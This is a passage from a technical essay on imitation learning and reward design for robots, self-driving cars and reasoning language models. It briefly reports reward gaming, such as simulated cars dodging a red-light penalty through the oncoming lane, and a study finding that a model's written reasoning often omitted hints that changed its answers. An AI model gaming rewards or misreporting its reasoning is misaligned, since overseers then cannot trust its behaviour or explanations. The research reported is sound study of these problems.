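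Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake per step in the demonstrator's situations, and let each of the task's $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1 point. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell gives the limit

$$\text{extra cost} \le \epsilon T^2$$

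With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ steps (just over three seconds at thirty commands a second), the limit is 10 points. The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil every step that remains. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task, and about 18.8 in a 200-step task.

The limit is much lower for a policy that keeps its error rate at $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself:

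$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,\epsilon T$$

Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If $u$ is 1, the limit is 0.1 points instead of 10. But if even the demonstrator could not recover, for example because a robot has already tipped too far, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues introduced *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger:

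1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and repeat.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In Mario, the demonstrator was a planning program, which could supply any number of corrections. People find this harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy and the person makes the machine oscillate, so the person struggles to give useful corrections. One popular variant lets the person decide when to take over, but the person may then steer the machine far from anything the policy would have done. Correcting a walking robot by hand is almost impossible, because nobody can specify the right target angle for every joint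 thirty times a second.

### How fast the error really grows

Behaviour cloning often does better than the quadratic limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied its usual form, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. They proved that the loss grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, some available policy can match the demonstrator exactly, and the policy uses the same network at every step. With $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the loss is at most about

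$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Sharing one network across all steps makes every step of a recording another example of the same rule. With a separate network for each step, the $T$ in the guarantee becomes $T^2$ again. Under the favourable conditions, even asking the demonstrator for corrections can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

Foster and colleagues also cloned policies for a simulated walker and an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards so that long and short tasks were worth the same, the gap between the clone and the demonstrator didn't grow with the length of the task. But their demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a similar network can probably copy well. People are less consistent, and according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), learning from fixed recordings can become exponentially harder as tasks get longer when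 the demonstrator's actions are noisy. Querying the demonstrator during training avoids this. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a related limit on learning from fixed recordings when no policy available to the learner can match the demonstrator.

Motor commands are also harder to copy than chess moves, because a program can get a move exactly right but a predicted force will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially, even if the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and small disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings, but the right way to correct an error in one makes errors grow in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't resemble the demonstrator.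 Any smooth, simple policy that copies the recordings well therefore risks destabilising one of the systems.

They built a system like this in simulation. Ordinary behaviour cloning started close to the demonstrator but drifted steadily away. Sending no commands or random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors stopped growing, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

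If disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from a fixed set of ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential error. A body on two legs is roughly this unstable. For example, if a weight sits on top of a light one-metre pole that is almost upright, the pole's tilt grows by about 11% every thirtieth of a second. Over 100 such steps without correction, a tilt of 0.001 degrees becomes about 34 degrees. But these are worst cases. The walker that Foster and colleagues cloned also had continuous motor commands, and its error did not grow exponentially.

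Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that don't require questioning the demonstrator repeatedly, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and completes them before checking the result. This gives a slightly wrong policy fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. It works if errors fade without any reaction from the policy. For example, if old errors shrink by 10% per step and each step adds a new error of up to 1 millimetre, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. Many robot arms come close to meeting this condition, because a fast controller at each joint pulls the arm towards its commanded position.

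The other remedy is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so the data includes small errors and their corrections. This also works when disturbances would otherwise grow, as long as the demonstrator can correct them. On the simulated HalfCheetah, enough noise improved cloning about as much as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, the noise helped reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse. Adding noise is easy when someone steers a robot arm by remote control, but much harder when an actor walks in a motion-capture studio.

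Most work on body motion largely avoids the problem by training in simulation with a reward for resembling the recording. The policy makes its own mistakes there and gets more reward when it returns to the recorded motion. Nobody has to supply the right action, because the program can score any pose. This method needs a lot of practice, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes can be risky on a real machine and takes a lot of computing in simulation. The policy also learns little about situations in which the simulator ends the run, such as a pose too far from the recording.

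### Recordings of a different body

Retargeting can add faults that weren't in the original motion. Suppose a person and a robot both have shoulders 50 cm above their hips, but the person's arms are 60 cm long and the robot's are 40 cm. A common shortcut multiplies the distance from the hips to the wrist by a fixed factor. With the arm straight up, the person's wrist is 110 cm above the hips and the robot's should be 90 cm above, so the factor is 0.82. With the arm hanging down, the person's wrist is 10 cm below the hips and the robot's should be 10 cm above, which no positive factor can produce.

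In *SPARK*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead gave the person's skeleton the robot's proportions and replayed the recorded joint angles on it. They also shortened or lengthened the path of the hips to suit the robot's legs. Without this step, a robot with short legs has to slide its feet to keep up. On the Unitree G1, the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets fell from 9.37 cm with an earlier retargeting tool to 1.60 cm. On four other humanoids, it fell by 65 to 76%. This distance doesn't measure how human the robot looked, and the earlier tool also tried to match the orientation of more body parts.

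A motion can have the right shape and still require impossible forces. The floor can push a foot up but can't pull it down, and it can resist sideways sliding only up to a limit:

$$f_z > 0, \qquad |f_x| \le \mu f_z, \qquad |f_y| \le \mu f_z$$

Here $f_z$ is the upward force on the foot, $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the sideways forces, and $\mu$ measures the grip. Wang and colleagues corrected the motion in stages. A program first kept the standing foot still and flat, lifted the other foot clear of the floor and stopped the limbs from colliding. It then searched for motor torques and floor forces that could produce the motion. Finally, it adjusted the motion and forces together. This also gave them torques for the robot's own body.

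How much the extra work helped depended on the motion. When Wang and colleagues edited a jump to go 1.4 times as high, they also had to make it last $\sqrt{1.4}$, or about 1.18, times as long, because gravity stays the same. The full correction reduced the final tracking error substantially. For a side flip, when they corrected only the shape, training stalled for about 500 rounds before it succeeded. Correcting the forces shortened the delay, and rewarding the policy for matching the calculated torques shortened it further. But when they only joined an unedited jump to a standing pose, the final error was about the same with or without the corrections.

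Some recordings don't suit the robot. In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) removed infeasible human motions by hand and discarded dog motions that bent the spine too much for their robot. Their trained policy takes human or dog movements directly as input, without retargeting, but they still needed retargeted motions to calculate the reward during training.

### A flip that nobody had performed

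For some machines, there is no existing demonstration to record. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to do a front flip. The robot was about the size of a child's bicycle, with a heavy jointed body in place of a rider. They wrote a controller that drove a simulated robot off a table, which gave it extra time in the air to turn over. The motion was a poor demonstration because the robot collided with itself, landed hard and needed a separate controller for the landing.

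They trained a policy to follow this motion from flat ground, and ended a run whenever it broke a safety limit. The policy had to depart from the reference to stay within the limits. They recorded its motion in simulation and used that as the new reference to train a second policy. With the new reference, the policy completed the flip without breaking a limit in 93% of simulated runs, compared with 49% with the original. The second policy then did several front flips on two real robots.

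The improved references helped even more with flips onto a box, again in simulation:

| Reference | Success, 26 cm box | Success, 70 cm box |
|---|---|---|
| Original flip off a table | 85.1% | 0% |
| After one round of imitation | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| After two rounds | 97.2% | 95.5% |

Making the improved references took earlier rounds of training, so their results reflect more training in total. Kim and colleagues didn't report results for a policy trained on the original reference for the same total time.

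The flip still took a lot of engineering. The reward had ten terms, most of which were penalties or rewarded balancing after the landing, and seven rules could end a run. A person also decided whether each result needed another round, and sometimes trimmed the motion by hand. The team didn't have to describe a flip in the reward because they had a reference motion, but someone first had to write a controller that could do a poor flip.

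### The demonstrator's limits and habits

The bicycle robot eventually did more than its first reference, which had started on a table. Demonstrations are often more limiting, because a reward for resembling the demonstrator falls when the policy does better. If the mass on the rail has to track the gentle 1.25-second trip, it loses reward by arriving in 1.1 seconds, even if the motor could withstand the extra heat. In *MIMIC-MJX*, the simulated rat similarly moved much more slowly with the rat-like controller than it could without it.

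A cloned policy can also learn to rely on the wrong part of its input. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) called this *causal confusion*, and explained it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, so the policy can predict the driver's actions very well with the rule "brake if the light is on", without using the view of the road. Including the light in the policy's input improves these predictions but makes the policy drive worse. When the policy drives, the light never comes on because nobody has braked, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

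Robot policies often receive their own previous command as an input, which can mislead them in the same way. In a log of the gentle trip sampled thirty times a second, the force falls by about 0.2 newtons at every step. A clone can fit the log perfectly by subtracting 0.2 newtons from its last command and ignoring the position of the mass. That clone won't correct for the change in position if something bumps the mass.

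Letting the policy act reveals the fault. More recordings of the same kind would not, because both rules would still fit them. De Haan and colleagues tried policies that relied on different inputs and chose between them using either the demonstrator's advice or the task reward. Training on an imitation reward in simulation has a similar effect, since a policy that ignores a bump strays from the recording and loses reward. This training does not correct a limp or a stiff elbow in the recording itself, because the policy earns reward for copying it.

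### Faults in the learned classifier

Methods such as AMP have further problems because the policy and the classifier train against each other. Kim and colleagues describe such methods as unstable and very sensitive to their settings. Ponton, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Environment-aware Motion Matching* that these methods have difficulty reproducing exact animations. Their own system avoids this by searching a library of recordings and playing back the best match, which suits games but would not control a robot's motors. Neither team measured these problems, but their descriptions are consistent with the earlier finding that AMP tends to reproduce only part of a large collection of recordings.

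This is a little surprising given the formula for the ideal AMP classifier. Suppose half the recorded transitions come from walking and half from trotting, and the policy only walks. It makes each walking transition twice as often as the recordings do, so it earns a style reward of 0.56 per step. It would earn 0.75 if it mixed the gaits in the recorded proportions, but it has to discover the trot first. Its early attempts would look like neither gait and earn close to 0, so small changes to the walk would lower its score. The policy can therefore get stuck in a local optimum and never learn to trot, as can also happen with hand-written rewards.

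Style and task weights that work well at the recorded speeds can fail slightly above them, so they may need tuning again when the commands change. With the weights used for the dog recordings, 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, a robot that moves like the dog but ignores its commands earns a total reward of 0.49. Suppose it now has to run faster than the dog ever did, and can earn 90% of the task reward by doing so. If the classifier gives the unfamiliar run a style reward of 0.3, the total is 0.51 and running is just worthwhile. If the style reward is 0.2, the total is about 0.45, and the robot does better by ignoring the command.

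### Improving an imitated policy by trial and error

Training can get past the demonstrator's limits by starting with imitation and continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning. Imitation gives the policy a rough version of the behaviour, so it doesn't have to discover a walk or a flip through random movements.

But the policy may lose its good style in the second stage. If the mass on the rail starts with the gentle trip and the second stage rewards only an early arrival, the best policy is again the full-force trip. The Atlas policy in *HuMBLE* similarly drifted away from its human style once training stopped using the recordings.

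Skills can disappear too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, give useful evidence on this, although their starting policy came from a simpler simulation instead of a demonstration. They first treated a four-legged robot as a single rigid body with weightless legs, and trained a policy to do flips and to push off walls. They then compared four ways of getting the same skills in a full simulation:

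- Plain reinforcement learning from scratch consistently failed to find the motions.
- A new policy that tracked a recording of the simplified motion learned fairly steadily, but often settled on a worse solution.
- Continuing to train the simplified policy directly on the full robot gave uneven results. Its performance dropped at first, and it sometimes lost what it had learned.
- Increasing the weight of the legs from 1% to 100% over 900 rounds of training, while the policy kept learning, worked best.

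For a backflip off a wall, the gradual method scored 19% higher than tracking the recording and needed 2,240 rounds instead of 4,610. Across five runs, its normalised scores varied by 0.004, compared with 0.23 for direct training. It also coped better with pushes. Kang and colleagues think this is because the policy kept reactions it had learned in the simple simulation, and because its training runs didn't end when it strayed from a reference.

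A real Unitree Go1 completed nine of ten ordinary backflips with the gradual method. With the policy from the simple simulation, it landed on its back because the policy hadn't learned to deal with the weight of the robot's legs. These results measure task success and don't show how natural the motion looked. The researchers also specified in advance when each foot should leave the ground and land, so the motions did not come from the reward alone.

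### Choosing between clips

A person who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to learn a reward without any demonstrations. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A network $\hat{r}$ then learned a reward that would explain the choices:

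$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 2})}}$$

Each sum is the total reward over a clip. If the totals are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, and if the first total is 2 points higher, it gives the first clip an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning trained the policy on this reward while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

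With comparisons, the judge can reward something better than any existing performance, and the method works for a body that no person or animal shares. But each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so 900 of them give at most 900 bits. DeepMimic's short walking clip contained far more, with about 1,300 numbers worth several bits each. A policy trained on comparisons alone must also happen to produce something slightly like a backflip before anyone can prefer it.

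People also have to keep judging the policy's behaviour as it changes. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting new comparisons during training, policies developed behaviour that the learned reward scored wrongly. In the game Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Comparisons can be combined with demonstrations. Kim and colleagues suggest using comparisons to improve the bicycle robot's flips, instead of having an operator decide when to start another round. They haven't tested this yet.

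Using a vision-language model to make the comparisons would save a person's time, but *PhySA* reported that such models can favour jerky movement. Human judges miss some problems too, since a clip doesn't show an overheating motor like the one in Olaf's neck.

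## Does the argument hold for driving and language models?

An odd gait may waste a robot's energy or wear out its joints, but the robot can still get where it is going. A car that drives oddly can cause an accident even if it never loses control, because other drivers have to predict what it will do, and they rely on conventions that a reward for safe travel doesn't specify.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 point if they pass safely and loses 1 point if they collide. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, so two copies of a policy that train together can learn either rule and earn the maximum. If they learn to keep left, they will collide with every person who keeps right, and their training would not have revealed the problem. A recording of human drivers would show which side people use. An engineer could also add a reward term for keeping right, but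 would have to think of every such convention in advance.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Thirteen of them rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. Rewarding these habits can lead to worse driving. For example, a penalty on changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

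For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven gave the crash a higher score.

It is easy to set the collision penalty too low. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a collision. If it crashes halfway through a 10 km trip, it earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns nothing. A penalty of 100 points would correct this, but a car that crashed frequently could still score higher than a parked one. If it crashes once every $D$ kilometres, it earns $D - 100$ points over that distance, so driving beats parking whenever $D$ is more than 100.

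Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Every one was shorter than their rough estimate of how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per crash. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still break even. The comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which came from work on a racing video game. A policy that could not yet drive safely could break even at these crash rates, but the trained cars did not necessarily crash this often, since a complete trip without a crash would normally score higher still.

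In the example, the crash penalty would have to be 500,000 points to require a realistic 500,000 km between crashes. But a policy still learning to drive would then score best by staying parked, like the mass on the rail when the effort penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

### Imitation with a reward for safety

Recordings of good drivers contain few crashes, so a policy that copies them can learn to avoid most collisions without a penalty for crashing. But the recordings also contain few examples of how to escape from danger. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the self-driving company Waymo, used reinforcement learning to train for these situations.

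They had more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco. Motion capture doesn't reveal a walker's motor commands, but a car's path is enough to estimate its steering and acceleration. Lu and colleagues could therefore add behaviour cloning directly to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

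The first part is the usual return, and the second is higher when the policy gives more probability to the human driver's actions. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but the reward is its main guide in situations missing from the recordings.

That reward had only two terms. The car lost up to 1 point per step as it came within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 points as it approached and crossed the edge of the road. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights, comfort or progress, because the car was supposed to learn those from the recordings.

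The researchers tested the policies in ten-second simulations in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to lead to a collision or near miss. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car hit something or left the road, for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the data:

| Training method | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
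|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation did about 0.4 percentage points better. The combined policy also covered less distance than either imitation method, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. A small reward for progress helped it cover more distance without making it much less safe, but a large one made its driving worse.

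The policy trained only by reinforcement learning swerved and accelerated abruptly. It often chose the most extreme commands, as the policies in Seyde and colleagues' simulations did. The combined policy chose commands in proportions similar to human drivers'. But this was a weak test of hand-written rewards, because Lu and colleagues had designed the two safety terms to supplement imitation, and the terms did not reward smooth driving or progress.

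The researchers also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the adversarial imitation policy by cause. The combined policy clipped an object or left the road in 10 failures, compared with 24 for adversarial imitation. However, 7 of its failures involved a wrong lane or a bad merge, while adversarial imitation had none. In another 15, a car replaying its recorded movements hit the combined policy's car, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, but might also have been surprised by a car that did something a person wouldn't.

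### Self-play without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained by *self-play*, without human driving data. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the road users, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, with up to 150 vehicles in each. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

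The reward had more terms than the two that Lu and colleagues used. The policy earned points for reaching its destination, staying near the centre of the lane and pointing along it. It lost points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with their paper, describes it as nine individually tuned terms.

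The controls also made the driving smoother. The policy could control the car's acceleration only by choosing how fast it changed, from a few fixed rates, and the simulator capped the result. When acceleration was about to switch between forwards and backwards, the simulator first set it to zero. The researchers found that this made it easier to hold a steady speed and produced smoother paths.

The researchers' most useful idea for reward design was to give each simulated driver its own random reward weights and feed those weights to the policy as an input. One policy therefore learned many driving styles. Some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. After training, the researchers could select a cautious style by changing the input, without retraining. An engineer tuning a robot's reward usually needs a new training run for each set of weights.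 Someone still has to write the reward terms and choose the range of weights, so the method can't supply a term that nobody thought of.

Random reward weights may also help the policy cope with unfamiliar drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, with a simple reward or one that included comfort and lane terms. With either reward, more training was not enough for the policies to generalise to traffic controlled by a different program. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as an effective remedy.

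Gigaflow's policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In one benchmark based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In a separate long simulation, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but the same policy controlled all the traffic, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would crash among people.

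Gigaflow scored 0.62 on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures realism by comparing simulated driving with recordings of real traffic. Several methods trained on human data scored lower. This is good evidence that demonstrations are not essential for realistic driving. But the reward specified many features of normal driving, such as keeping to the lane, obeying signals and avoiding abrupt movements. All the tests were also in simulation, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of having to find them in camera images.

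### Rules that self-play doesn't discover

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their policy. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, their two policies had driving scores of 29 and 30, while Gigaflow had scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better-studied one trained on only 57 years of driving. Their results are therefore weak evidence against Gigaflow, but they show in detail how self-play can go wrong.

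In their simulator, a red light was represented by a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA's definition of a violation differed from the one used in training. Gigaflow had very few violations even though, as far as the researchers could tell, its red-light rule was similar.

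The policy's behaviour at side roads is an even better example of an unfamiliar convention. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a give-way line, so a person driving on the main road would expect the other car to wait. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to coordinate without using the human rule.

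The policy's behaviour at pedestrian crossings would also alarm people. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crossing in only 14% of the scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%. The pedestrians followed fixed paths in training, so the policy never had to deal with someone who hesitated or stepped back.

Sisask and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for crossing the give-way line, because drivers in Tartu usually need to stop there only if another car is coming. They suggest fixing the red-light loophole with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. Failure to give way is harder to penalise, because they haven't found a general formula for deciding whether a car has given way. They propose using human driving data for behaviour like this.

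### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how little human data would be enough. They gave their policy 1 point for reaching its destination, took 1 point away for a collision or for leaving the road, and trained it by self-play. They also cloned a short recording of human driving to produce a second policy, $\tau$, which they call an *anchor*. The anchor stayed fixed while the main policy, $\pi$, learned to minimise

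$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the usual reinforcement learning objective. The second compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Suppose the anchor is equally likely to slow down or keep its speed. If the main policy slows down 30% of the time, the penalty is about 0.09 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If it slows down 1% of the time, the penalty is about 1.61. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the policy adjusts human habits, but large when it almost never does something that people often do. The comparison covers situations that the main policy reaches itself, so the penalty still applies when that policy departs from the recordings.

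The researchers tested the policies among cars that repeated recorded human movements. For comparison, they included SMART, a model trained by imitation:

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
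| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. With ten minutes of data, the overall result was worse than with none. The anchor more clearly reduced the severity of crashes. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a policy with an anchor.

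The anchor also made the cars less hurried, raising the average time to finish a scene from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rush without it to discounting, which also favours the full-force trip for the mass on the rail. People usually want to arrive on time, but they don't treat every tenth of a second of travel as a loss.

Thirty minutes of human data raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The papers may have used different versions of the test, so these scores may not be directly comparable with Gigaflow's 0.62. SMART's driving was the most realistic by this measure, at 0.755, but it collided more often than the anchored policies. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving as the reference for self-play, and Applied Intuition reports that this raised realism from about 0.70 to 0.74.

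Cornelisse and colleagues' version of self-play without human data had no reward terms for comfort, lanes or traffic lights. The experiment therefore shows that a little human data can improve a very simple reward, but not that it would improve Gigaflow's. It also used more recorded data than the thirty minutes of demonstrations, because the maps, starting positions and destinations came from real traffic too. These are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they still give the policy information about where people drive.

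*TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation penalties tie self-play to recorded driving and keep it from exploring further. Some researchers still train without these penalties. *SHRED* (2026), for example, uses no human trajectories and trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rewards and physical models for each.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language model's policy chooses the next piece of text instead of a motor command. If the task is to solve mathematics problems, the task reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reasoning that the model writes before its answer corresponds to a robot's gait, and it can vary in clarity and length.

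In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described two models. It trained one of them, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and rewarded it only for correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, neither of which reduced its reward.

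DeepSeek began training R1 on thousands of readable worked examples. During reinforcement learning, it also added a hand-written style term that rewarded the model for the share of its reasoning that was in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable text. As with the Atlas policy in *HuMBLE*, good examples at the start don't guarantee good style later if the reward ignores style.

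R1-Zero's reasoning also grew much longer during training. The reward did not penalize length, just as a reward for speed does not penalize energy use. But extra text can help a model solve a hard problem, whereas a robot gains little from vibrating its feet, so length is a poor measure of waste unless accuracy stays the same.

Developers can add a penalty for long answers, but it can slow learning. When training *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI compared several answers to the same question. The shortest earned a bonus of 0.5 points if correct, and the longest lost 0.5 points whether or not it was correct. This slowed learning early in training, so the company first trained the model without the penalty and added it later. Engineers who train walking robots often increase effort penalties gradually for the same reason.

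The comparison with robots is imperfect because R1-Zero had already learned to predict a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, before reinforcement learning began. This earlier training is a form of behaviour cloning, so R1-Zero had learned from demonstrations, unlike a robot trained from random movements. Without that training, the model would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward.

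The other difference is that a gait is the behaviour itself, while written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed R1's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. Examples of clear reasoning can teach a model to write clearly, but a reader who wants to check its answer also needs the reasoning to match how the model reached it.
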